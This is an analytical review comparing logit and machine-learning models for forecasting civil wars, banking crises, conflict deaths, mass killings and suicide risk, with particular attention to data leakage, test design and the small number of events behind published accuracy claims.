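In *Seeing the Forest through the Trees*, Muchlinski, Siroky and colleagues (2018) accepted that the published curves were wrong. They said a team member had posted the wrong code and data for the years after 2000 and had then lost parts of the originals, but they insisted that they had run a real out-of-sample test. When they rebuilt the test from scratch, they got very similar results. The results were not identical because both the random forest and their method of filling in missing values involved chance.

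Muchlinski and colleagues objected to splitting the data at 1989, because the end of the Cold War had sharply changed the pattern of civil wars. That change could reasonably explain the forest's poor score in the 1990s, but a forecaster working in 1989 would have faced it too. They also noted that Colaresi and Mahmood (2017) had split the data at the same point and still found that random forests beat logit. They regretted the mistakes but stood by their findings.

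The forest's lead in cross-validation, which neither critique had explained, turned out to come from the missing values. Using the same folds for tuning and scoring was not the cause, since the forest still led in Wang's nested cross-validation, which separates the two steps, with an AUC of 0.92 compared with 0.76 to 0.80 for the logits.

### How the missing values gave away the answer

*Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) re-examined the dispute as part of a wider study of civil war prediction. In the rebuilt test data for the years after 2000, more than 95% of the values were missing, and 70 of the 90 variables had no values. Muchlinski and colleagues had filled the gaps with software that used both the earlier data and the outcomes of the test years.

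Suppose a country's farm exports are missing for a year in which a civil war began. The software uses the record of the war to fill in a figure typical of countries at war. The forest then predicts the war from a figure that was itself based on the war.

This leak helped the forest more than the logits. The filled-in figures for farm exports clustered in narrow ranges, with separate peaks for war and peace. A tree can isolate such a range with two cuts, but a plain logit can only make predicted risk rise or fall steadily as exports increase. In a simulation with a single variable, Kapoor and Narayanan deleted values and filled the gaps in the same way, and the forest's apparent accuracy rose as they deleted more.

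When Kapoor and Narayanan filled the gaps using only the training data, the forest's AUC for the years after 2000 fell from 0.95 to 0.64. The three logits scored 0.54, 0.57 and 0.68, so the forest no longer had its claimed advantage. The test included only about 20 onsets, which gives each figure a standard error of roughly 0.07, so the difference between 0.64 and 0.68 is not evidence that the best logit beats the forest. Kapoor and Narayanan did not recommend testing any model on data with so many gaps.

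The apparent support from other studies was not independent, because Colaresi and Mahmood, and Wang in his comment, had used the filled-in dataset for 1945 to 2000 that Muchlinski and colleagues had released. After correction, the AUC of Colaresi and Mahmood's forest fell from 0.91 to 0.75, while that of Fearon and Laitin's logit rose slightly, from 0.77 to 0.79. The table shows Wang's AUCs before and after correction. In the last column, the models were trained on the years before 1988 and tested on later ones.

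| Model | Original | Corrected, cross-validation | Corrected, later years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fearon and Laitin's logit | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Collier and Hoeffler's logit | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.77 |
| Hegre and Sambanis's logit | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| Random forest | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.73 |
| AdaBoost (boosted trees) | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.77 |
| Gradient boosted trees | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.75 |

In cross-validation, the best flexible model's lead over the best logit shrank from 0.14 to 0.01. On later years, the best logit was ahead by 0.03, but this difference too could easily be due to chance. The corrected scores may still be slightly too high, because Kapoor and Narayanan filled in the missing values in each test set as a whole, whereas a forecaster might receive the data one country at a time.

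### The wider search for errors

Kapoor and Narayanan began with 124 papers on civil war prediction from 2016 to 2021. Twelve of these forecast civil war, tested their models on held-out data, and shared complete data and code. Four of the twelve had data leakage, and they were the only four that claimed complex models beat logit. All four had appeared in leading journals.

The fourth paper, by Kaufman and colleagues (2019), had a different leak. Its models predicted whether a civil war was under way, but their variables included other researchers' codings of the same wars. The paper reported accuracies of 99.0% for boosted trees and 98.7% for a logit. Without the leaking variables, these fell to 97.4% and 97.2%. Predicting that each country would stay as it was the year before, at war or at peace, was right 97.5% of the time.

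Readers could not have found any of the four leaks from the papers alone. Kapoor and Narayanan therefore proposed a 21-question form on which researchers would have to explain why their test data were separate from their training data and why each variable was legitimate. They found that the form would have exposed all four leaks. It works only if researchers answer correctly, and readers still need the code to check their answers.

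Kapoor and Narayanan also collected 22 reviews from other subjects, which had found leakage in a total of 294 papers in 17 fields, from medicine to computer security. The count on their website has since grown. Leakage is therefore widespread, but these figures can't be used to estimate the share of all machine-learning studies it affects, because they looked for reviews that had reported errors. They expect the true number to be higher, since most reviewers had read only the papers, not the code.

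### Gains from the method and gains from the data

The flexible models did not clearly beat the logits, even though the logits had not been designed to forecast. This is consistent with the theory and simulations on small numbers of events. A penalised logit built for prediction might have done better still.

The choice of variables made more difference than the choice of method. In the corrected cross-validation, the best of the three logits had an AUC 0.09 higher than the worst, while the best flexible model's AUC was only 0.01 higher than the best logit's. But none of these comparisons fully separates the two effects. To separate them, a researcher would have to fit a ridge logit and a random forest to the same 90 variables, and then fit both to the short list from one of the earlier studies. Comparing the two models on the 90 variables would show what the method adds when there are many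 variables, and comparing each model's results on the long and short lists would show what the extra variables add.

These results also do not rule out that flexible models would have an advantage with better data. Most of the variables change slowly from year to year, and some, such as rough terrain, do not change at all. Ward and colleagues argued in 2013 that data on smaller areas and shorter periods, along with newer methods, were already making conflict forecasts more accurate.

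More detailed data do not necessarily contain more wars, however. Blair and Sambanis (2020) made forecasts for periods as short as one month and reported that a model with variables chosen from theory predicted better than several alternatives, but their test data had only 11 onsets. Kapoor and Narayanan calculated that the model's AUC of 0.85 had a 95% confidence interval from 0.66 to 0.95, and that its lead over each of four alternatives could be due to chance. Nine of the 12 papers they examined gave no measure of uncertainty for such comparisons.

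### Wars that begin after a long peace

Warnings of civil war are more valuable to a government trying to prevent one when they concern a country that has been peaceful for decades, rather than a country where a recent war already suggests there may be another. They are also the hardest warnings to give. Beck and colleagues noted that the time since the last war was one of the few variables that predicted conflict between countries fairly consistently. If past violence predicts civil wars similarly well, a model lacks one of its best predictors in a country with no recent violence.

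An overall AUC can hide this weakness. Suppose 50 countries each have a 4% chance of civil war every year, and 100 others each have a 0.2% chance. The base rate is then about 1.5%, close to the real one. A model that uses only each country's group has an AUC of 0.79, about the same as the corrected logits. But it gives each country the same score every year, so it cannot predict when a war will start. It also cannot distinguish among the 100 safer countries, where one onset in 11 occurs.

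Kaufman and colleagues' results show another form of the same problem. Ongoing wars are easy to predict because most wars last more than a year, but a forecaster who repeats last year's outcome misses every new war. High accuracy in predicting ongoing wars is therefore no evidence that a forecaster can predict new ones.

To predict an onset after a long peace, a model needs information that changes shortly before the fighting, such as reports of protests, arrests or troop movements. A fair test would score these onsets separately, counting false alarms only among countries that had also been peaceful for years. Such a test would have very few events, because the standard dataset has 28 onsets from 1990 to 2000, only some of which followed a long peace.

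## Studies of past banking crises

Banking crises are rarer than civil wars in the data researchers use, and they often occur in many countries at once. Two careful comparisons, both co-written by central bank economists, reached opposite conclusions about whether machine learning predicts these crises better than logit.

### How an early-warning model works

An early-warning model estimates the probability that a banking crisis will begin within a set window, because nobody can predict the exact quarter. *An evaluation of early warning models for systemic banking crises* (Beutel, List and von Schweinitz, 2018) uses a window of 5 to 12 quarters ahead. This gives policymakers at least a year to act but is close enough to the crisis for economic data to show signs of trouble. The model sends a signal when the probability is above a threshold.

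The choice of warning window affects which quarters are included in the data and how they are labelled. For the British crisis that began in the third quarter of 2007, Beutel and colleagues labelled the eight quarters from the third quarter of 2004 to the second quarter of 2006 as pre-crisis. They left out the crisis itself and the four quarters before it, which were too close to the crisis for a useful warning. They labelled quarters as tranquil if there was no crisis in the following three years.

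A crisis began in 22 of about 2,440 country-quarters (0.9%), but 171 of the 1,780 quarters in the analysis (9.6%) were pre-crisis. The higher base rate adds little information because the eight quarters before a crisis are nearly the same event observed eight times.

An older method, the signalling approach, monitors one indicator at a time. Graciela Kaminsky and Carmen Reinhart popularised it in a 1999 study of banking and currency crises. An indicator such as credit growth signals a crisis when it passes a threshold, which researchers choose by comparing correct signals with false alarms. One common measure is the false-alarm rate divided by sensitivity, so an indicator that signals in 60% of pre-crisis periods and 20% of tranquil ones scores 0.33. The method is easy to explain, but each indicator works like a decision tree with a single split, so unlike a logit, the method cannot weigh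 fast credit growth against a healthy trade balance.

### Relative usefulness

Researchers in this field usually score signals by relative usefulness. If μ is the weight on missed crises, and the miss rate is the share of pre-crisis periods without a signal,

loss = μ × miss rate + (1 − μ) × false-alarm rate

relative usefulness = 1 − loss / (the smaller of μ and 1 − μ)

The divisor is the loss from always signalling or never signalling, whichever is smaller. A perfect model scores 1, and a model no better than these two fixed rules scores 0.

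Suppose a model signals in 7 of 10 pre-crisis quarters and 20 of 100 tranquil ones. Its miss rate is 30% and its false-alarm rate is 20%. With μ at 0.5, the loss is 0.25 and the usefulness is 1 − 0.25/0.5 = 0.5. Raising μ to 0.6 increases the loss to 0.26 and lowers the usefulness to 1 − 0.26/0.4 = 0.35.

With μ set at 0.5, each missed quarter in this example counts as much as ten false alarms. This is because one more missed quarter raises the miss rate by ten percentage points, while one more false alarm raises the false-alarm rate by one point.

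### Logit ahead: 15 countries since 1970

Beutel and colleagues compared logit with a single decision tree, a random forest, a support vector machine and k-nearest neighbours. The last method scores a case by the share of events among the most similar past cases. Their data covered 15 advanced economies, with 13 crises before the test period and nine during it. The ten variables included credit, house prices, share prices, investment and the current account, which is mainly the balance of trade. For credit, prices and several others, they used the gap between the current value and its trend, calculated almost entirely from past data.

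They tuned the machine learning methods only on data from before the third quarter of 2005. From then until 2016, they refitted every model each quarter, using only quarters whose outcome was already known. The table shows the results with all ten variables and μ at 0.5. The test covered 60 pre-crisis quarters and 241 tranquil ones.

| Method | Usefulness, fitted data | Usefulness, new data | Correct signals | False alarms | Brier score, new data |
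|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | 0.51 | 0.61 | 45 | 35 | 0.125 |
| Single tree | 0.67 | 0.13 | 18 | 42 | 0.255 |
| k-nearest neighbours | 0.96 | −0.06 | 4 | 31 | 0.217 |
| Random forest | 0.99 | 0.00 | 10 | 41 | 0.199 |
| Support vector machine | 0.93 | −0.19 | 9 | 81 | 0.240 |

The random forest fitted the data almost perfectly, but its forecasts were no more useful than never signalling a crisis. Logit caught 75% of the pre-crisis quarters, and 56% of its signals were correct. The second figure is high partly because 20% of the test quarters were pre-crisis. Logit was the only one of the five methods with a better Brier score than a constant forecast of 7.5%, the share of pre-crisis quarters before the test. That constant forecast would have scored about 0.175.

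Logit also did best when the models used only credit and asset prices, or only external variables such as the current account. With only general economic variables such as growth and inflation, every method did worse than never signalling. Two AUCs in this last group that seem to favour machine learning are probably errors. The single tree signalled in 74% of tranquil quarters and 13% of pre-crisis ones, yet its reported AUC is 0.82. If one threshold applied throughout, its AUC could not have exceeded 0.36, so the software may have reversed the ranking.

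With credit and asset prices as predictors, the forest ranked quarters almost as well as logit (AUC of 0.73, compared with 0.74), but its usefulness was only 0.25, compared with logit's 0.37. The choice of threshold probably explains much of this gap. Beutel and colleagues set thresholds on the training data, where a forest gives pre-crisis quarters much higher probabilities than it gives similar quarters it has not seen.

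### The overfitting explanation

Beutel and colleagues attribute the poor forecasts to overfitting. They point out that even someone who knew every true probability would make mistakes. If half of all quarters had an 80% chance of being pre-crisis and the other half a 20% chance, the best possible signals would have a miss rate and a false-alarm rate of 20% each, for a usefulness of 0.6. A model that scores 0.99 on its training data has probably fitted a lot of noise. They also cite an economic simulation by Boissay, Collard and Smets in which forecasts from the true probabilities missed about a third of crises, and a logit model did nearly as well.

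However, random forests normally fit their training data almost perfectly, and many still predict well. The tuning may have made overfitting worse here. To choose settings, Beutel and colleagues held out every possible block of 12 consecutive quarters, for all countries at once. These blocks often split the eight quarters before a crisis. When a pre-crisis quarter was held out, other quarters before the same crisis were in the training data more than half the time, which favours settings that fit individual crises too closely.

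The chosen settings are consistent with this. The single tree had no penalty for complexity, and the forest considered nine of the ten variables at each split, which makes its trees similar and reduces the benefit of averaging them. The researchers suspected that trees grown on such closely related data would be too alike.

Logit's results were also easier to interpret. The base rate of pre-crisis quarters was about 9.6%. Lowering the current account by one standard deviation raised the estimated probability of a pre-crisis quarter by 4.5 percentage points on average. Raising the credit gap by one standard deviation added 3.8 points, investment 3.6 and house prices 3.0.

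### Trees ahead: 17 countries since 1870

In *Credit growth, the yield curve and financial crisis prediction*, Bluwstein, Buckmann and colleagues (2021) tried to predict crises one or two years ahead, using yearly data for 17 advanced economies from 1870 to 2016. They excluded the year of each crisis and the four years after it, both world wars, most of the 1930s, and years with missing data. This left 1,249 country-years, of which 95 (7.6%) came shortly before one of 49 crises.

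Their 12 variables included domestic credit growth, the slope of the yield curve (the long-term interest rate minus the short-term rate), and the average of each across the other countries. The best model used extremely randomised trees, a variant of the random forest that picks possible cut-offs at random and keeps the best of them.

The main test was five-fold cross-validation, repeated at least 100 times with different random folds. The researchers always kept the two years before a crisis in the same fold. They also ran a test in time order for the years after 1945. The table shows the AUCs from both tests.

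| Model | Cross-validation, 1870–2016 | Time order, 1946–2003 | Time order, 2004–2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely randomised trees | 0.870 | 0.748 | 0.870 |
| Random forest | 0.855 | 0.735 | 0.846 |
| Support vector machine | 0.832 | 0.700 | 0.911 |
| Neural network | 0.829 | 0.770 | 0.872 |
| Logit | 0.822 | 0.704 | 0.867 |
| Single tree | 0.759 | 0.727 | 0.867 |

In cross-validation, when both models identified 80% of pre-crisis years, the extremely randomised trees had a false-alarm rate of 18% and logit had one of 31%. With 95 pre-crisis years and 1,154 others, each model would give about 76 correct signals, with about 208 false alarms for the trees and 358 for logit. Precision was therefore about 27% for the trees and 18% for logit. The trees gave no warning before six of the 49 crises, including Japan's in 1997. Some false alarms came more than two years before a crisis, and others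 may have been real dangers that policymakers averted.

Bluwstein and colleagues used Shapley values, which divide each prediction into contributions from the individual variables, to see what the models had learned. The yield curve and credit growth, at home and abroad, mattered most. Global credit growth had little effect below about 3% a year, but the risk rose sharply above that. They did not report a logit that included a variable for this threshold, and the trees' advantage over such a logit might be smaller.

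### Leakage through the calendar

Most of the 2007–08 crises began within months of each other, which creates an unusual kind of leakage. If all countries share the same figure for global credit in 2006, that figure identifies the year. A flexible model can learn from the countries in its training data that 2006 came before a crisis, and use this to "predict" crises in the other countries.

Bluwstein and colleagues shuffled the global figures across years, so that they contained no economic information but still identified the year. Trees given only these shuffled figures had an AUC of 0.82. The researchers therefore calculated each country's global figures from all the other countries, so that the values differed slightly between countries in the same year. Trees given only one of these new variables had an AUC of about 0.6.

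The study also compared several ways of forming the cross-validation folds. With completely random folds, the extremely randomised trees had an AUC of 0.91. Keeping the two years before each crisis in the same fold gave the main result of 0.87. Also keeping all countries' observations for the same year together lowered the AUC to 0.77, mainly because the models predicted the 2007–08 crisis less well. The trees' AUC was at least 0.04 higher than logit's however the folds were formed, so leakage between observations from the same year does not explain their whole lead.

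### Why the two studies disagree

| | 15 countries since 1970 (logit ahead) | 17 countries since 1870 (trees ahead) |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Quarterly | Yearly |
| Crises | 22 | 49 |
| Variables | 10, with house prices but no yield curve or global credit | 12, with the yield curve and global credit but no house prices |
| Warning | 5–12 quarters ahead | 1–2 years ahead |
| Main test | Time order, from 2005 | Cross-validation |

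The studies' robustness checks rule out several of these differences as the main cause. When Bluwstein and colleagues extended the warning period to four years, the trees still scored 0.83, compared with 0.77 for logit. The trees also outperformed logit when the researchers added house prices or measured most variables as gaps from trend.

Beutel and colleagues changed the weight on missed crises, the method of removing trends, the starting year and the source of crisis dates. In these checks, the usefulness of logit with all ten variables stayed between 0.49 and 0.53, while no machine learning method with the same variables exceeded 0.06. Changing the source of crisis dates affected the results most. With the new dates and only credit and asset prices as variables, k-nearest neighbours scored 0.31 and logit 0.09.

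The type of test matters more. Bluwstein and colleagues' time-ordered results for 2004 to 2016 cover almost the same period as Beutel and colleagues' test, and logit did about equally well in both, with AUCs of 0.87 and 0.85. Bluwstein and colleagues write that machine learning also outperforms logit in time-ordered tests, but none of the differences they found there was statistically significant. For 2004 to 2016, the AUC of extremely randomised trees was only 0.003 higher than that of logit.

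Much of the trees' advantage in cross-validation may also come from the older data. In one check, the researchers used only the 901 country-years with separate figures for household and business loans. Most of these are from after 1945, because earlier figures are largely missing. With the usual 12 variables, logit and the extremely randomised trees both had an AUC of 0.83. This group included only 52 pre-crisis years, so the check could easily have missed a small difference.

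The amount of training data is one likely reason why the forest failed in one study and matched logit in the other over nearly the same years. *New Forecasting Methods for an Old Problem* (du Plessis and Fritsche, 2022) lists crisis dates from the database that Bluwstein and colleagues used. By those dates, 12 of the crises began in 2007 or 2008, and none began between 2004 and 2006 or after 2008. Models trained on the long history could therefore learn from at least 37 earlier crises, compared with 13 in Beutel and colleagues' data.

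The studies also count different crises. Beutel and colleagues left out those with purely foreign origins because their model could not represent crises spreading between countries. Their data show no 2008 crisis in Germany, Sweden or Belgium, but the longer database does. In Germany, credit was shrinking relative to the economy before 2008, so a model needs information from abroad to predict a crisis there. The global variables provided that information, and the trees were well suited to capturing the threshold in global credit. Neither study tested the other's variables and crisis definitions together, so nobody knows how much each difference contributed.

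Training data may also explain why k-nearest neighbours, neural networks and especially combinations of models beat conventional methods on European data in *Toward robust early-warning models* (Holopainen and Sarlin, 2015). According to Beutel and colleagues, more than 95% of the pre-crisis periods in that study fell in the test period, so the first forecasts depended on a handful of earlier observations.

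### Later comparisons

Most other comparisons favour machine learning. A 2019 working paper by Casabianca, Catalano and colleagues reported that boosted trees outperformed logit across 100 advanced and emerging economies.

du Plessis, in *A Horse Race of Machine‐Learning Methods to Predict Banking Crises*, compared 13 methods on four decades of quarterly data from 19 advanced and emerging economies. Random forests forecast best overall, including in tests in time order, although the results for individual countries suggested a more varied choice of method. One of the three measures was the mean absolute error, which is a poor guide for rare events. When fewer than half of cases are events, a forecaster with no other information minimises it by giving every case a probability of 0%.

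*New forecasting methods for an old problem* (du Plessis and Fritsche, *Journal of Forecasting*, 2025) compares 13 methods on the same 17 countries and 147 years that Bluwstein and colleagues used, with every forecast made in time order. Random forests and gradient boosting performed best, with 77% "correct forecasts" according to the paper's 2022 version. If this means ordinary accuracy, it is worse than always forecasting "no crisis", which would have been right about 96% of the time.

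The two studies of this long history also differ on which variables matter. Du Plessis and Fritsche found investment in fixed capital the most important, and adding the yield curve did not improve their forecasts, perhaps partly because their models already included short-term and long-term interest rates separately. They also predicted crises one year ahead instead of one or two. A method can therefore outperform others repeatedly without consistently identifying the variables policymakers should watch.

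### How many independent crises there are

If crises struck countries independently at the average rate of 3.6% a year, about one of the 17 countries would have a crisis in a typical two-year period. Twelve countries had one in 2007 or 2008. By du Plessis and Fritsche's dates, 12 countries also had crises from 1929 to 1931, nine from 1920 to 1922, and eight in 1907 or 1908. These four waves account for 41 of the 90 crises since 1870.

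Countries in the same wave are not fully independent evidence, because they may share a cause, such as a worldwide credit boom, or have banks that lend to one another. A model will therefore probably either detect a shared cause in many countries or miss many crises together.

Beutel and colleagues' data are even more concentrated in time. Eight of the nine crises in the test period began between the third quarter of 2007 and the first quarter of 2009, and the ninth was Italy's in 2011. The first eight account for 52 of the test period's 60 pre-crisis quarters. Of the 13 earlier crises, five began in 1991. Grouping crises that began close together leaves about six episodes for training and two for testing.

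This makes logit's 75% sensitivity much less certain than it appears. If the 60 pre-crisis quarters were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from 63% to 84%. With nine independent crises, it would run from roughly 43% to 92%, and with only two independent episodes, a percentage would have little meaning.

The usual significance tests do not capture all of this uncertainty. To measure it, Beutel and colleagues repeatedly resampled the training data in blocks of eight quarters, keeping all countries together. This allows for dependence between crises in the training data, but the test crises stayed the same every time. The results therefore show that logit's lead in predicting the 2007–09 crises does not depend on small changes in the earlier data, but not that logit would also lead in the next crisis. Beutel and colleagues caution that one global crisis dominates their test.

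Bluwstein and colleagues report standard errors below 0.001 for their cross-validated AUCs, but these measure only how much the average changes with the random choice of folds. Repeating the cross-validation makes the average more stable without adding any crises. In their time-ordered test, they found no significant differences using a standard comparison of AUCs that treats country-years as independent. A test that allowed for country-years that share a crisis would probably have given even less evidence that one model was better.

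Researchers can get more events by including more countries and types of crisis. *Do International Reserve Holdings Still Predict Economic Crises?* (Giannakis, Gogas and colleagues, 2025) uses a dataset of 184 currency, banking and debt crises from 79 countries between 1970 and 2017. A larger dataset helps most if the additional crises happened at different times and for partly different reasons. Another 20 countries that all had banking crises in 2008 would mostly add observations of the same wave of crises.

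## Forecasts and alarms in live use

Researchers who test models on past wars and banking crises already know when those events happened, so even careful researchers can choose a test period, a crisis definition or a set of variables that happens to suit one model. Publishing the forecast before the outcome prevents this. It also stops researchers from dropping awkward cases afterwards or filling gaps in the data with information from the war they are trying to predict, as happened in the civil war studies. Vesco, Colaresi and Hegre (2022) argue in *The Results of a Prediction Competition* that scoring models on the future separates real signals from "illusions of predictability" that come from fitting the past.

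Live tests are slow, however. For the rarest events, a year of forecasts may cover only one occurrence or none.

### Armed conflict

The Violence & Impacts Early-Warning System (VIEWS), run by researchers at Uppsala University and the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO), publishes monthly forecasts for whole countries and for grid cells of about 55 by 55 kilometres. *ViEWS2020* (Hegre, Bell and colleagues, 2020) describes a version that estimated the probability of at least 25 battle deaths in a country in a given month, or at least one in a cell. For countries, it combined 16 models, weighted by how well they had predicted earlier outcomes. Most were random forests, but two were simulations built around a logit, so the system uses machine learning and econometrics together.

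In a test on 2016 to 2018, the first version of VIEWS overestimated the risk that conflicts would continue and underestimated the risk in peaceful countries, such as Eritrea. The team therefore added data on protests, coups, elections and droughts, as well as models trained only on the outbreak of conflict. These outbreak models predicted poorly by themselves but improved predictions of new conflicts when combined with the other models. The forecasts VIEWS published from July 2018 to December 2019 did about as well as its earlier tests on past data had suggested. That is good evidence against serious leakage in those tests, but it doesn't show that the system beat a simple rule.

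The VIEWS team has run two competitions that allow such a comparison. In the first, teams forecast changes in the number of deaths in Africa from October 2020 to March 2021. Vesco and colleagues report that the models beat a baseline, the best individual models were complex ones, and a combination of all the entries did significantly better than the average entry. But *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction challenge* (Hegre, Vesco and colleagues, 2025) reports that on common scores, most of the models lost to a rule that always predicted no change. How well the complex models did therefore depends on the baseline and the score.

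### The 2023/24 competition

For the second competition, 13 teams submitted 24 sets of forecasts in June 2024. They used data up to April to forecast deaths in conflicts involving a state for each month from July 2024 to June 2025. They also submitted forecasts for each year from 2018 to 2023, using data up to October of the previous year. No deaths occurred in 87% of country-months and 99% of cell-months.

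Each team had to give probabilities for different numbers of deaths, because a single best guess hides the risk of a sudden large war. A 1% chance of 120 deaths has nearly the same average as the certainty of one death, but an aid agency would prepare for them very differently. The main score, the continuous ranked probability score, is

score = sum over all x of (forecast probability of at most x deaths − outcome)²

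where the outcome is 1 if at most x people died and 0 if more did. It amounts to adding up the Brier scores for every possible number of deaths, so lower is better. Suppose a forecast gives a 90% chance of no deaths and a 10% chance of 101. If nobody dies, the score is 101 × 0.1², or 1.01. If 101 people die, it is 101 × 0.9², or 81.81.

The table shows average scores for 2018 to 2023. The tree-based entry comes from *Forests of Uncertaint(r)ees* (Mittermaier, Bohne and colleagues, 2025), which forecasts only for cells in Africa and the Middle East. The cell averages are calculated from the paper's yearly figures.

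| Forecast | Countries | Cells |
|---|---|---|
| No deaths anywhere | 56.84 | 0.449 |
| Deaths continue as in the last known month | 158.16 | 2.145 |
| Any of the past 12 months is equally likely to recur ("Conflictology") | 49.36 | 0.506 |
| The same, including neighbouring cells | – | 0.448 |
| Random draws from 20 years of records | 56.17 | 0.449 |
| Tree-based entry | – | 0.436 |

Forecasting no deaths anywhere gives a score equal to the average number of deaths. Conflictology improved on this by 13% for countries, using only each country's own recent deaths. Projecting the last known month forward did worst, mainly because of 2023, when it repeated the death toll of October 2022 for every month of the year and scored 679 for countries, compared with 54 for forecasting no deaths.

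The trees beat the best simple rule in every year, but by only 0.3% to 10%. The margin was smallest in 2021 and 2022, when far more people died. Mittermaier and colleagues found that the trees' yearly scores followed the number of deaths almost perfectly, so the score depends more on how violent a year was than on how good the model is. Their simulations suggest that small differences in the average score can reflect sizeable ones in places where fighting occurs. When they compared models only in countries and years with some violence, the trees clearly outperformed the simple rules.

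They also tried a logit for the first step of their model, which estimates whether a cell will have any deaths at all. According to a footnote, it did worse than the trees by a factor of two to three, a much larger gap than in the corrected civil war studies. This is likely because the training data had many more events, with up to about 17,000 cell-months with deaths, compared with 116 onsets in the civil war data. However, many of those cell-months belong to the same few wars, and the comparison used past data.

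In the live test, the simple rule did better than the results for past years would suggest. In February 2025, with more than half of the forecast year over, Conflictology led the rankings for both countries and cells, according to PRIO. The VIEWS team had added it late, on the scoring committee's advice, so most teams had not built their models with it in mind. Its closest competitors for countries were a Bayesian regression for counts and the model in *Forecasting Densities of Fatalities from State-based Conflicts using Observed Markov Models* (2024), which treats countries as moving between states of conflict. For cells, its closest competitors were Mittermaier and colleagues' trees, which later ranked first among all the teams' entries. That ranking covers only the teams' entries, so it doesn't show whether the trees also overtook Conflictology.

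A single year is also a weak basis for ranking country forecasts, because a few wars account for so many of the deaths. From August 2024 to July 2025, 77 countries had at least one conflict death, but Ukraine had 57,166, more than three times as many as any other country, according to *Dynamic Attention (DynAttn)* (2025). A model that happened to be right about Ukraine would score better than one that correctly predicted several small wars.

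### Where, when and for whom

Conflict forecasts are better at identifying dangerous places than at predicting when violence will occur. Mittermaier and colleagues' model gave a cell in Cameroon, near the Nigerian border, less than a 1% chance of any deaths in months when many people died there. It also predicted higher risk for whole clusters of cells around active fighting, but only some of those cells then had deaths.

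VIEWS's forecasts have had the same problem. For the Kenya–Somalia border in the first half of 2023, the system predicted more than seven deaths in 19 cells. Only seven cells had that many, so at least 12 of the 19 warnings were wrong. *The geometry of conflict* (2026) uses this example to show that the forecast closely resembled a blurred map of the previous year's deaths. A newer model, ShapeFinder, predicted more than seven deaths in eight cells. This is only one example, but the difference between 19 and eight warnings would matter to an aid agency deciding which districts to supply.

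Very little is known about what governments do with these forecasts. PRIO's *VIEWS-PIN* (2026), a report to a funder, names the British, German and Canadian governments as users but says they rarely tell the team how they use the forecasts because of political sensitivities. About 2,300 people downloaded VIEWS datasets from a United Nations data platform in 2025. The report rates the project's contribution to earlier or better-targeted aid as "moderate", but says the team cannot find out what decisions followed. The Food and Agriculture Organization may eventually provide better evidence, as it is working with VIEWS on a conflict index for a fund that would release money before a food crisis. The fund's rules would take the forecasts into account automatically, so researchers could compare each payment with the forecast that triggered it.

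### Mass killing

The US Holocaust Memorial Museum's Early Warning Project ranks more than 160 countries each year by their risk of a new mass killing, which it defines as an armed group deliberately killing at least 1,000 civilians within a year because they belong to a particular group. It does not forecast genocide separately, partly because too few genocides have occurred to train a model on (*Why We Assess Risks of Mass Killing Rather Than Genocide*).

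*A new statistical approach to assessing risks of state-led mass killing* (2014) describes the econometric and machine-learning models the project began with. One was a logit with only two inputs, the predicted risks of civil war and of a coup attempt. It represented the theory that rulers kill civilians when they feel threatened. Another was a random forest that used all the variables from the other models and a few more.

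In *A new project wants to forecast mass killings before they happen* (2015), an interview on the political science blog The Monkey Cage, the project reported that its models had ranked Egypt, Nigeria and South Sudan among the highest-risk countries before state-led mass killings began there. These were the only onsets in about two years, which implies a base rate of roughly 1% a year. According to the interview, that period was too short to judge the forecasts with much confidence. Catching three events out of three is consistent with a true sensitivity anywhere from 44% to 100%, and it does not show how many other high-ranked countries had no mass killing. Three events are also too few to show whether the logits or the forest ranked countries better.

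Goldsmith and Butcher (2017) evaluated five-year forecasts of genocide and politicide, the mass killing of political opponents, after the forecast periods had ended. The forecasts correctly identified between 33% and 50% of the events, with a false-alarm rate of around 10% and AUCs from 0.81 to 0.96. If four of 160 countries had such an event in five years, forecasts of this quality would identify one or two of them and wrongly flag about 16 others. Most of the warnings would be false, but they could still help a diplomat choose about 18 countries to study closely.

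In *Countries at Risk for Mass Killings 2018–19*, the Early Warning Project lengthened its forecast window from one year to two because governments need time to plan and act, and because the exact timing of a mass killing is hard to predict. The project describes its ranking as a starting point for discussion, so a high rank does not call for any particular action. This makes it hard to tell whether anyone ignored a warning.

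### Suicide

Suicide models have a longer history of use on individual people, and health services can act on their alarms directly. In 2019, Belsher and colleagues reviewed models from five countries. Most classified patients well overall, with scores of 0.80 or higher, but had a precision of 1% or less for future suicides, according to *Developing a risk prediction model for death at first suicide attempt*. Such low precision is expected given the low base rate of suicide. The number of models has grown substantially since, but their value in assessing patients is still disputed, as the 2025 review *Prediction models for self-harm and suicide* notes.

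More flexible models have not solved the problem. *Complex modeling with detailed temporal predictors does not improve health records-based suicide risk prediction* compared a lasso logit, a random forest, a neural network and a combination of methods with an earlier, simpler model for predicting suicide attempts and deaths in the 30 or 90 days after a medical visit. The more complex models and more detailed predictors did not improve the predictions.

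The best-documented system in live use is REACH VET, which the US Veterans Health Administration runs for its patients. Each month, its model estimates every patient's risk of suicide over the next 30 days and flags the top 0.1%, about 6,800 people a month in 2021, according to *Retraining the veterans health administration's REACH VET suicide risk prediction model*. Local staff receive the list, and clinicians contact each person, check that they are getting the care they need, and review their treatment plan. *Addressing Suicide in the Veteran Population* reports that in early validation studies, the flagged veterans had a suicide rate 30 to 60 times higher than usual.

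*Evaluating the accuracy of the Veterans Health Administration's REACH VET suicide prediction model* reports that REACH VET's precision in use is 0.05% for deaths by suicide and that it misses 98.1% of them. With 6,800 people flagged, that precision amounts to three or four deaths a month. About 200 of the administration's patients died by suicide in an average month of 2021, so even a perfect model that flagged 6,800 people would have had a precision of at most 3%.

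On these figures, a flagged patient was roughly 15 times as likely to die by suicide within a month as the average patient. This is well below the early estimates of 30 to 60 times, although differences in the patients and periods studied may explain part of the gap. It is still much better than a simple rule based on one risk factor. For example, veterans in contact with the administration's programmes for people in the criminal legal system have a suicide rate of about 150 per 100,000 a year, just under four times the rate among its other patients.

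Among veterans involved with the legal system, the model identified 17.6% of suicides, compared with 1.9% among all patients, but its precision only doubled, to 0.10%. Sensitivity was higher largely because the model flagged a much larger share of this group, about 2% if the group's yearly suicide rate was 150 per 100,000. The model predicted suicide attempts and deaths together better, but still with low accuracy.

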